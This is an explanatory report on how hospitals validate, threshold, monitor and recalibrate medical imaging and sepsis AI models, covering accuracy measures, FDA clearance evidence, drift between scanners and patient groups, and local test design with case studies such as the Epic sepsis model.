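# Validating, monitoring and recalibrating medical AI at each hospital, and how the work affects adoption

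## What a hospital takes on with each AI model

Medical imaging AI is software that analyses images such as X-rays, CT scans and mammograms and gives doctors results such as a mark on a suspicious spot, a measurement, or an alert to read one scan before the others. Developers usually train a model on images that experts have already labelled, then freeze it and sell the same version to many hospitals. Those hospitals have different scanners, scanner software and patients. A model that performed well where its developer tested it can do worse at the next hospital. It can also get worse at a hospital where it used to work because of drift, a change over time in the scans or the patients.

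A hospital that buys an AI model has to test the finished model on its own patients before relying on it (local validation) and keep checking it once it is in use (post-deployment monitoring). Most products are for imaging, but models that predict a patient's risk from health records, such as the risk of sepsis, require much the same work.

### One chest CT, from scanner to report

A patient with a persistent cough has a chest CT scan. The scanner turns its X-ray measurements into cross-sectional images and sends them to the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), which the hospital uses to store and view medical images. A routing rule identifies the scan as an adult chest CT and sends a copy to a model that looks for lung nodules, small spots that are usually harmless but occasionally an early cancer. The model gives the scan a score. If the score reaches a set value, called the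 decision threshold, the software marks the spot and returns the marked images to the PACS. Otherwise, the radiologist sees no mark. The radiologist then reads the whole scan, accepts or dismisses any mark, and writes the report.

The same scan may also show a broken rib or a clot in a lung artery. The nodule model is a single-task model, so it has no output for either. Detecting them requires other models or, more often, just the radiologist.

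A hospital takes on six jobs with each AI model. The first is to test the model on its own scans. The second is to connect the model to the PACS, the system that stores its scans, and decide which scans go in and where the answers come out. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, the Royal College of Radiologists' 2026 guidance, gives an invented example of a routing problem. An emergency department installs a model that moves abnormal head CTs to the top of the reading list, but the model is not authorised for children. A child with a bleed in the skull waits several hours for a report because the radiographer who noticed the bleed assumed the software would flag it. The department then adds a routing rule that sends every child's head CT to the top of the list.

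The hospital also has to set the threshold, or at least decide whether the manufacturer's default suits it, and then monitor the model. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a department that updated its nodule-measuring software and then compared the old and new versions on the same chest CTs. The two versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the measured size differed enough to change the follow-up. Someone has to correct problems like these by moving the threshold, adjusting the scores or getting a repaired version from the manufacturer. If no correction works, the hospital needs a way to withdraw the model without halting its reading list. Radiology Business' *AI-enabled devices lacking validation data prior to FDA clearance* reports that 60 of 950 AI devices authorised in the US had at least one recall, and that nearly half of the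 recalls came within a year of clearance.

The manufacturer has a legal duty, called post-market surveillance, to monitor how its product performs across all its customers. It also has to investigate and fix faults. The hospital has to check that the model works on its own patients and scanners, and decide whether staff should keep using it.

### Measuring accuracy on 1,000 patients

Testing, threshold-setting and monitoring all rely on a handful of measures, and one invented example is enough to define them. Suppose a hospital runs the nodule model on 1,000 chest CTs for which it already has a reference standard, meaning the best available answer, such as a biopsy, a later scan or an expert review. Of these patients, 100 have a nodule that needs follow-up and 900 do not. The model gives each scan one of four scores, which its maker presents as the probability of such a nodule. (Real models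 give a continuous range.)

| Model's score | Patients | With a nodule | Without a nodule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 10% | 150 | 15 | 135 |
| 1% | 700 | 5 | 695 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

Put the threshold at 40%. The model now marks the 150 scans in the top two rows. Of these, 80 are true positives and 70 are false positives. Below the threshold are 20 missed nodules (false negatives) and 830 correctly unmarked scans (true negatives). Three measures follow:

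- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model catches: 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model leaves alone: 830 / (830 + 70) = 92%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of marked scans that really have the condition: 80 / (80 + 70) = 53%.

PPV is the measure radiologists notice, since it determines how often a mark wastes their time. It depends heavily on how common the condition is. At a hospital where only 20 patients in 1,000 have such a nodule, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 16 true positives and about 76 false ones, a PPV of 17%, with no change in the model.

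The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, can be calculated without choosing a threshold. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a nodule has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without one, with a tie counting as half. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. Each of the 40 nodule patients in the top row scores higher than 890 of the patients without a nodule and ties with 10, which counts as 895 wins. Adding up the other rows in the same way gives 83,375 wins, so the AUC is 83,375 / 90,000, or about 0.93. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1, so most people would consider this a good model.

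At a threshold of 80%, the model marks only 50 scans, 40 of them correctly, so PPV rises to 80% and specificity to 99%. But it misses 60 of the 100 nodules, so sensitivity drops to 40%. At a threshold of 10%, the model catches 95 nodules but raises 205 false alarms. The AUC is 0.93 at every threshold because the ranking of the patients doesn't change, so a hospital can't use it to choose a threshold. The right threshold depends on how bad a missed nodule is compared with a false alarm, and on how many extra marks the radiologists have time to look at.

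Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, plotted the published accuracy figures of authorised devices and found some with a high AUC but very low sensitivity or specificity. The Royal College of Radiologists gives a clearer example from breast screening. After a routine software upgrade to the mammography machines, an AI model's recall rate, the share of women it would call back for more tests, tripled to nearly 50%. Staff set a new threshold for the upgraded software, and the recall rate returned to normal while sensitivity for cancer stayed high. The model could evidently still tell suspicious mammograms from ordinary ones and only needed a different threshold.

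Calibration, the remaining measure, is how closely the scores match the actual probabilities. In the table, they match almost perfectly. Of the 50 patients with a score of 80%, 40 (80%) have a nodule. The 40% and 10% rows also match exactly, and in the bottom row the observed rate is 0.7% against a predicted 1%. If the model halved every score, the order of the patients would be the same and the AUC would still be 0.93, but 80% of the patients with a score of 40% would have a nodule. A hospital that kept its threshold at 40% would then find 40 nodules instead of 80. Doubling the scores or halving the threshold would fix this without retraining the model, and this kind of fix is called recalibration.

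### What clearance shows

Before a US hospital can buy such a model, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to authorise it through one of three routes. Under the 510(k) route, the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device of low to moderate risk that have no predicate. Premarket approval, for high-risk devices, requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. Almost all AI devices take the 510(k) route. In *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, Mesko (2026) counts 1,553 devices with 510(k) clearance, 40 with De Novo authorisation and 21 with premarket approval.

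FDA clearance has some value to a hospital. AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* quotes the agency's description of its check as "a focused review of the devices' overall safety and effectiveness", which includes whether the manufacturer's studies were diverse enough for the intended use. Harrison.ai, an Australian company, asked the FDA to partially exempt radiology AI from 510(k) review if the manufacturer already had a related cleared device, and offered monitoring after sale, transparency and training in return. *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* (康, 2026) reports that the FDA rejected the request in a final order that took effect in September 2026. Monitoring in hospitals supplements the review before sale.

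Clearance does not establish how well the model will work in a particular hospital, whether it will make the radiologists there more accurate, or whether patients will be better off. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI for measuring plaque in the heart's arteries, adds that clearance does not establish that two products on sale would give comparable results on the same patient.

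There is little published evidence for the devices on any of these points. Windecker and colleagues found that 505 of 903 devices had a reported clinical performance study, 218 were reported to have had none, and 180 had no information either way. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, looked only at imaging. Of the 717 devices, 208 (29%) had clinical testing, and 33 (5%) had a prospective test, which follows new patients instead of reusing stored scans. Only 56 (8%) had a test that included a human user, although nearly all of these products exist to help a human reader. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and journals and found only three devices with a study of patient outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

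The FDA summaries behind some of these figures leave out most of what manufacturers submit, as Carey noted in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. Some manufacturers will have done tests that the summaries omit, but those tests are little help to a hospital choosing between products unless the manufacturer shares the results.

### How many devices, and how many test sites

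The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, of which 1,230 (76%) were in radiology, by Mesko's count. The latest decision on it dates from 29 June 2026, and the FDA calls the list "not a comprehensive resource", according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Considerably fewer than 1,230 models read scans for disease. Of the 723 radiology devices on an earlier list, 268 were image-processing software, 73 came under the code for X-ray tomography and 54 under one for ultrasound, according to *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*. Many of these are scanners with AI built in, or software that cleans up or measures images.

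The public record does not show how many of the devices were backed by data from only one hospital. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, reviewed the summaries of 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. The summaries for 564 of them (82%) gave no number of sites. Among the 127 devices with a reported number, the median was four sites and the middle half ranged from two to seven, so at most about a quarter can have had a single site. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives a higher figure for 2024, when 38% of the models with a reported number of sites had data from one hospital. The two figures cover different years and leave out every device with no published number of sites, so neither is a share of all devices on sale.

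Testing at several sites is at least becoming more common. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used a language model to extract test details from 1,227 summaries, and checked a sample against human reviewers. The share that mentioned testing at several sites rose from 20% to over 50% across the period they studied, while prospective testing stayed at around 10%. Testing at several sites matters because testing at only one can miss a weakness. PharmaNewsIntel's *Medical AI Device Evaluation Process Could Mask Vulnerabilities* reported a case study in which models that did well on patients from the US National Institutes of Health did much worse on patients from two other centres. Even a model tested at seven sites has probably not been tested on the scanners of the hospital that is about to buy it.

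### Why most models answer one question

A developer who wants to build a nodule detector needs thousands of chest CTs, each reliably labeled as showing a nodule or not. A reliable label usually requires agreement between two or three experts, or a pathology result. A rib fracture detector needs a new set of labels, as does a detector for any other finding. Developers have therefore focused on conditions where scans are plentiful and the question is clear. According to Works in Progress, stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of models, while few models cover the spine, the thyroid or the head and neck. The 510(k) route probably reinforces this pattern, because a new device must have the same intended use as its predicate, which makes it easiest to clear a product that answers the same question as one already cleared.

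Hospitals can buy an orchestration platform, which sends scans to many models through one connection. Each model still works on its own, so the radiologist gets a list of separate answers. Each model can also make its own kind of mistake, which local staff have to discover. One radiologist told Works in Progress about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they make bright streaks on the image.

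Broader products are starting to arrive. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026) for mid-September included chest X-ray software built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. In November Harrison.ai announced that its software for drafting radiology reports had received the FDA's breakthrough designation, which brings priority review but not permission to sell (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). Mesko found no authorised device that uses generative AI as of September 2026, and in August the FDA (2026) was still asking for comments on how to regulate such devices. A model that covers thirty findings would spare a hospital many separate connections, but the hospital would still have to check the sensitivity, the false alarm rate and usually a threshold for each finding.

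## Why accuracy changes between hospitals and over time

A frozen model gives the same image the same score every time, so if its accuracy changes, the cause is a difference in the scans, the patients, or the way doctors diagnose and record the disease. Researchers call such a difference between hospitals domain shift, and a change at one hospital over time drift. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* points out that local validation can catch domain shift, but detecting drift requires continued monitoring.

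There are three main types of change. In input drift, the scans look different but a given appearance still means the same disease, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. In prevalence drift, the disease becomes more or less common but looks the same. In concept drift, the same appearance comes to mean something else. These changes often happen together. For example, a hospital that opens a cancer clinic gets sicker patients, more tumours and perhaps a new scanner.

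### Scanners and image processing

Two mammography machines can produce images of the same breast with different contrast, sharpness and noise. A radiologist may barely notice the difference, but an AI model's scores can shift. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) measured this in a Swiss screening programme with six sites and three types of machine. They used a commercial model to score 22,673 mammograms from 0 to 100. They then found the threshold that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity for each machine and for all the scans together. The overall threshold was 23.

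| Machine | Flagged at 23 | Sensitivity at 23 | Machine's own threshold | Flagged at own threshold | Sensitivity at own threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Siemens | 23.5% | 90.5% | 37 | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| GE | 22.7% | 90.5% | 30 | 17.2% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 5.0% | 65.7% | 16 | 8.4% | 77.1% |

At the shared threshold, the model missed 12 of the 35 cancers on Philips scans. Radiologists working without AI had found 33 of the 35, so most were visible. Lowering the threshold to 16 reduced the misses to eight. The model probably scored these cancers too low because of its training data, which an executive at the manufacturer said came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Thirty-five cancers is a small sample, and the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same scans, which makes the machine-specific results look somewhat better than they would on new patients.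 The difference in scores is more certain because it is based on thousands of scans, and Philips scans still scored about 10 points lower after adjustment for age, breast density and other patient characteristics.

Changing the scanner doesn't always change a model's accuracy. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (2025) describes a model for detecting a lung cancer biomarker in digitised microscope slides. When researchers scanned one hospital's slides on three makes of scanner, the AUC stayed between 0.87 and 0.88. At two outside hospitals it was 0.77 and 0.81. Those hospitals supplied only 95 and 76 slides, so part of the gap could be chance. The rest may come from differences in the patients or in how each laboratory prepares tissue.

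### Different patients, and models that recognise the hospital

A model's sensitivity depends on how advanced the disease is in the patients it is used on. Works in Progress describes a 2022 study in which a pneumonia model performed poorly on subtle or mild cases, and on patients with other lung conditions that resemble pneumonia. Such a model would miss a larger share of cases at a clinic that sees people early in their illness than on a ward full of severe cases.

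A model can also learn misleading patterns from differences between patients, as Zech, Badgeley and colleagues found in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They trained and tested research models on 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

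A pneumonia-detection model trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.80 on new patients there and 0.72 at the NIH. The AUC of a model trained at the NIH fell from 0.75 there to 0.70 at Mount Sinai. Neither model did significantly worse in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to reveal a modest drop.

The researchers then trained a model on both Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. Its AUC was 0.93 on new patients from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.82 in Indiana. The 0.93 was also misleading, because the model's AUC was only 0.81 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.73 on the NIH patients alone. Nearly all the pneumonia was at Mount Sinai, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.86. A neural network could identify which of those two hospitals an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was the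 metal marker that staff place in the corner of the image to show left and right.

To check whether the models were using the hospital as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between Mount Sinai and the NIH. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.74 on new patients from the same two hospitals and 0.73 on patients in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.90 at those two hospitals but fell to 0.64 in Indiana.

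### The effect of disease rate

PPV falls where the disease is rarer, even for a model with no such shortcut, as it did in the nodule example. If a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and 10% of a hospital's patients have the disease, then of 1,000 patients it flags 90 of the 100 who are ill and 90 of the 900 who are healthy, so PPV is 50%.

At a hospital where 2% have the disease, the model marks 18 of the 20 ill patients and 98 of the 980 healthy ones. PPV is 18 / 116, or about 16%, so five of every six marks are wrong. In general:

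PPV = (sensitivity × disease rate) / (sensitivity × disease rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − disease rate))

An unmarked scan, by contrast, is more reassuring at the second hospital, where only 2 of 884 unmarked patients are ill, compared with 10 of 820 at the first.

*ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, describes an authorised model that detects unsuspected clots in the lung arteries with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%. Where 3% of patients have such a clot, 63% of the model's alerts are false.

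The disease rate can vary almost as much within one hospital. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2025), 38.4% of patients with major trauma had a brain bleed, compared with 9.6% of those with minor trauma. The invented model above would have a PPV of 85% in the first group and 49% in the second. The disease rate can also change quickly. *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Support Tool* (2021) followed a COVID-19 model at 12 US hospitals. In one week of November 2020, 20.4% of the X-rays were from patients with COVID-19. From January to March 2021, the share was 4.8%, although the later count covered only X-rays that triggered the decision-support software. A drop of that size would lower the invented model's PPV from 70% to 31%.

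Differences in disease rate probably explain much of the variation in PPV between four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria reported in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026). They tested one model on 940 patients at the manufacturer's default threshold. Fluid around the lungs was present in 4.3% of patients at one hospital and 32.9% at another, and PPV for that finding ranged from 14% to 89%. If the model's overall sensitivity of 84% and specificity of 87% had applied at every hospital, the difference in disease rate alone would have made PPV range from about 22% to 76%. But sensitivity also varied, from 69% to 91%. Basar and colleagues call the comparison between hospitals exploratory because some findings had very few cases at some sites. All the patients had also had a CT scan, so disease was probably more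 common among them than among chest X-ray patients in general.

### Changes in diagnosis and record-keeping

Concept drift can happen when a new disease appears. Hazy patches in both lungs already had several familiar causes, and in 2020 COVID-19 became a leading one within months. The link between image and diagnosis can also differ between departments. Zech and colleagues note that many of the NIH X-rays showing a collapsed lung also show the chest tube used to treat it. A model could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It would then miss untreated patients in the emergency department, who most need the diagnosis.

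A model can also change the link between patient data and the recorded diagnosis. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics. Researchers often use those orders to decide who had sepsis, so the model appears more accurate than it is.

Sometimes a model's accuracy changes only because findings are recorded differently. Radiologists score suspicious areas on prostate MRI with a system called PI-RADS, which has been updated from version 2.0 to 2.1. *Using Artificial Intelligence as a Risk Prediction Model* cites a study by Bertelli and colleagues in which models trained on version 2.0 data did little better than guessing on version 2.1 data. At Mount Sinai, labelling software inflated the pneumonia rate by counting an X-ray as positive even if the report only raised pneumonia as a possibility.

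### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems' sepsis model is a well-known case of a model doing worse than its maker reported. Epic, which sells records software to hospitals, released the model in 2018 to score patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 past hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, gives an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. Sensitivity was 33% and PPV 12%, according to the review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. MedCity News (2021) reported that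 the model raised alerts on nearly a fifth of all patients.

Part of the gap came from how sepsis was defined. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it had identified sepsis from billing codes, which are imprecise. Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would reduce false alarms, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold does reduce false alarms, but it can't catch more cases, and the model was already missing two-thirds of them. This version's accuracy varied widely at other hospitals, with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*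 (2026).

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains that the first version used the same fixed weights everywhere, while the second learns from each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed both versions through 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version did clearly better on the same patients, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Yet as of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version, while 95 had moved to the new one.

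Even with local training, the hospitals needed different thresholds to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Michigan had to set its threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37, so Michigan would miss more cases if it copied Emory's setting. PPV at these thresholds ranged from 13% to 26%. Wong and colleagues suggest that differences between the hospitals' patients explain part of this variation. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan, and sepsis that develops later, in someone already ill in hospital, is harder to predict.

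Accuracy also depends on local routine. In the first hour of a visit, the model has no reliable score until a blood count comes back. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the sepsis criteria before the model had a reliable score, compared with 10% at Emory. The study left these patients out of its accuracy figures. Counting them would lower the share of Michigan's sepsis cases that the model caught in time from 60% to about 42%.

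### Patients outside the approved population

A hospital can also use a model on patients it was never meant for. The main example is children, whose organs differ from adults' in size and shape, and whose bones have growth plates that can look like fractures to software trained on adults. The Royal College of Radiologists reports that in 2022 the American College of Radiology warned about an AI tool that had failed to detect a brain bleed in a child. The Royal College adds that for 41% of devices it is unclear whether they are suitable for children, and advises hospitals to get written confirmation from the vendor. A test on the hospital's adult patients would not reveal errors in children.

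### How much accuracy varies, and when it matters

Works in Progress reports accuracy drops of up to 20 percentage points when models run on data from other hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026) cites a systematic review by Yu and colleagues in which most of the radiology models did worse on outside data than in their developers' own tests.

Some models lose little accuracy on outside data. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) reviewed six studies. A commercial prostate MRI model's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.91 on outside data, while its sensitivity and specificity each stayed within a point of their original values. A chest CT model's AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.90. The AUC of a brain MRI model for multiple sclerosis fell from 0.95 to 0.93 when its training data included computer-generated images, but was only 0.84 on outside data when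 it was trained without them. Better training can evidently prevent some of the loss. In *Deep learning–based CT lesion analysis and radiological burden stratification* (2026), a model that outlines diseased lung did about equally well on scanners from three manufacturers, although the groups were small.

A model can do well on average but poorly at some hospitals, so a hospital can't tell from the published average how well the model will work there. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025) describes how 41 models that outline brain tumours performed on patients from 32 institutions. Most models did well at most institutions and noticeably worse at several. The top-ranked model failed on some scans even at institutions that had contributed to its training data. *Development and evaluation of artificial intelligence tools to estimate volumetric breast density*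 (2026) reports similar results across most screening sites, but its models for Siemens machines were consistently better at one site than at another.

Changes over time can be sudden or gradual. A sudden change often follows a specific event, such as the mammography software upgrade that tripled one model's recall rate, so staff know when to check. But if family doctors slowly start referring healthier patients for chest CT, the disease rate falls a little each month and PPV falls with it, with no particular date or week that stands out.

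Not every change does harm. Rescanning the lung cancer slides altered every image but hardly changed the AUC. Concept drift, by contrast, can lower accuracy while the images look the same as before. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026) cites a study of a large series of chest X-rays in which measures of change in the images and in the model's outputs behaved differently from its accuracy. A statistical drift test can therefore detect a change, but a hospital needs confirmed diagnoses to tell whether the model is making more mistakes.

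## Testing a model on the hospital's own patients

A hospital's image archive (PACS) already holds thousands of scans from patients whose diagnoses have since become clear. Before buying a model, the hospital can do a retrospective local test, running the model on a batch of these scans and counting its mistakes without affecting anyone's care. Trillium Health Partners, a community health system in Mississauga, Canada, ran this kind of test on a commercial chest X-ray model whose developer reported a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 93%. *The Challenge Dataset* (Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, 2022) reports a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 83% on Trillium's 250 most recent X-rays.

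Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, advises hospitals to test a model on their own data even if it has the CE mark required for sale in Europe, and to repeat at least part of the test after every update. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that the American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine had approved the first practice parameter (a formal professional standard) for imaging AI.

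The hospital defines the model's intended use, selects a sample of scans from its own patients, chooses a reference standard and sets pass marks. It then runs the model on those scans, examines the results by scanner and patient group, and decides whether to use it.

### The intended use

The hospital first writes down which patients and scans the model will handle and what staff will do with the output. Trillium considered using its model to sort chest X-rays from outpatients, wards and the emergency department, so that radiologists would read the abnormal ones first. The software looks for ten kinds of finding in and around the lungs, but patients with other abnormalities would also wait longer if it didn't flag their X-rays. Sanayei and colleagues therefore counted any missed abnormality as an error, which probably explains part of the drop in sensitivity. Testing only the ten findings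 would have given a higher sensitivity but wouldn't have tested the use Trillium was considering.

The test patients also have to match the patients the model will be used on. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York tested a mammography model before introducing it. Many of its patients had already had breast cancer, so the team made a separate group of 200 mammograms from women who had had breast-conserving treatment. AuntMinnie's *AI's performance in clinical settings may differ from literature* (2025) reports that centres with many such women have particular reason to doubt published accuracy figures.

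### Which scans, and how many

The simplest test set is every eligible scan from a fixed period. Consecutive scans have the hospital's real mix of patients, scanners and disease, so the test gives a realistic PPV and shows how many false alarms radiologists would face each week. Staff who pick cases by hand tend to choose memorable ones. The period should be recent enough to cover the current scanners but old enough for follow-up results to have arrived. *ESR Essentials* adds that the data must be independent of the model's development, so a hospital that supplied training scans has to leave those patients out.

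The number of scans depends mainly on how rare the condition is. To estimate a sensitivity p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the hospital needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

patients who have the condition. For an expected sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² = 138.3, or 139 confirmed positives. If 1% of scans are positive, the hospital has to draw about 13,900 consecutive scans to find them. Accepting a margin of 10 points cuts this to 35 positives and about 3,500 scans. Specificity is rarely the problem, because any consecutive sample has plenty of patients without the condition.

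Showing that a model exceeds a minimum sensitivity takes more cases. Suppose the true sensitivity is 90% and the hospital wants to be confident that it is above 85%. With 139 positive cases, a result of 90% has an interval from 85% to 95%, but about half of such tests would come out lower by chance and fail. Sanayei and colleagues calculated that an 80% chance of passing requires 304 positive cases. If the true sensitivity is 95%, 68 are enough.

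### What an enriched sample saves

A hospital can search its reports for positive cases instead of drawing 13,900 scans. An enriched sample of 278 scans, with 139 positives and 139 negatives, estimates sensitivity just as precisely. Staff can also add rare or difficult cases that a consecutive sample might not contain.

Trillium added 160 such X-rays to its 250 consecutive ones. They included 40 with critical findings, 20 with unusual findings, 20 with a single abnormality and 40 of poor quality. The other 40 showed a collapsed lung, half of them with a chest tube, to check whether the model was detecting the tube instead of the collapse. Sensitivity was only 50% to 53% on the critical, unusual and single findings. A radiologist reviewed the errors and found that the model had missed an obvious pneumomediastinum, air in the centre of the chest that can signal a surgical emergency. Three research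 models tested alongside it missed the same case. A random sample might not have included such a case.

The PPV measured on an enriched sample does not apply to the hospital's real patients. A model with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% has a PPV of 90% in the half-positive sample, but only about 8% among real patients, of whom 1% have the condition. A hospital can correct for this by putting the measured sensitivity and specificity and its own disease rate into the PPV formula, but no formula can correct for badly chosen cases. Sensitivity comes out too high if staff pick large, obvious tumours and too low if they pick only difficult cases, which is a reason to report the difficult cases separately, as Trillium did. *Deploying Radiology AI That Works, Helps and Endures* notes that many services combine consecutive and enriched samples.

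### The reference standard

The cheapest reference standard is the original radiology report, which staff can search by computer. But reports leave out findings that the radiologist missed or that seemed irrelevant at the time. If a model correctly detects a finding the radiologist missed, the test counts it as a false positive. Expert review costs more, and biopsy results or later scans exist only for some patients. Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, call the reference standard a practical bottleneck.

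Guy's and St Thomas', a large London hospital trust, tested Aidoc's software for finding lung clots on CT scans ordered for other reasons. In *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, Ambrogio, Verdon and colleagues (2025) ran the software on consecutive scans from 5,042 patients, and it marked 93 scans as showing a clot. Two radiologists independently reviewed those 93 scans and 107 randomly chosen unmarked ones without seeing the software's results, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed a clot in 81 of the marked scans. The original reports had missed 11 of those 81 clots, so a test against the reports alone would have put the software's positive predictive value at 75% instead of 87%.

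The reviewers dropped one unmarked scan as unsuitable and found clots in three of the other 106. Ambrogio and colleagues calculated sensitivity as 81 / (81 + 3), or 96.4%. For the figures on the full group, they assumed that none of the 4,842 unmarked scans left unreviewed contained a clot. That is very hard to believe, because if only three of the 4,948 unmarked scans had contained clots, the chance of picking all three in a random sample of 106 would have been about one in 100,000.

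If the rate of 3 in 106 held for all the unmarked scans, the software missed about 140 clots and its sensitivity was 37%. Three cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 17% to 74%. The true figure is probably above 37%, since 140 missed clots would mean that 4.4% of the patients had a clot, compared with 1.3% to 2.6% in most earlier studies. If 2.6% of the patients had a clot, sensitivity would be about 62%. But researchers in several of those studies also reviewed only a small share of the unmarked scans, so they may have undercounted clots too. Ambrogio and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the number of missed clots. The clinical team judged the software's performance satisfactory.

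Reviewing more unmarked scans narrows the estimate of missed clots only slowly. Even if radiologists had checked 300 and found no clots, the true rate could still have been as high as 1%, or about 50 missed clots. Searching the reports of all the unmarked scans would have added little work and found every clot that a radiologist reported and the software missed.

Choosing scans by the model's output therefore causes a different problem from choosing them by diagnosis:

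| How the hospital chose the scans | Sensitivity and specificity | PPV and calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consecutively | Reliable | Reliable |
| By diagnosis (enriched) | Reliable if the cases are typical | Distorted |
| By the model's output | Distorted unless reweighted | Reliable within each output group |

### Pass marks

The hospital should set its pass marks before anyone sees the results, because it is easy to justify a lower mark afterwards. Trillium required the lower end of the confidence interval to be above 85% for ordinary X-rays, 80% for critical findings, 70% for unusual ones and 60% for poor-quality images, which radiologists also struggle to read.

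Memorial Sloan Kettering tested the model against the manufacturer's targets, which were to rate more than 90% of cancers as elevated risk and more than 60% of cancer-free mammograms as low risk. The model rated 73% of the cancers that radiologists had caught as high risk and 19% as intermediate, a total of 92%, which appears to meet the first target. But it both rated the cancer as elevated risk and marked the right location in only 80% of cases. Among cancers that radiologists had not caught at screening, it rated 36% as high risk. A target needs to specify whether a cancer counts as detected if the model marks the wrong location, and which cancers matter most.

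Overall agreement is a poor test of an AI tool when the condition is rare. *Construction and application of high‐quality development model for public hospitals* describes a hospital that tested its AI tools on 10,000 past cases and then required more than 90% agreement in a three-month pilot. If 1% of scans are positive, software that never flags a scan would pass, because it would agree with the radiologist 99% of the time.

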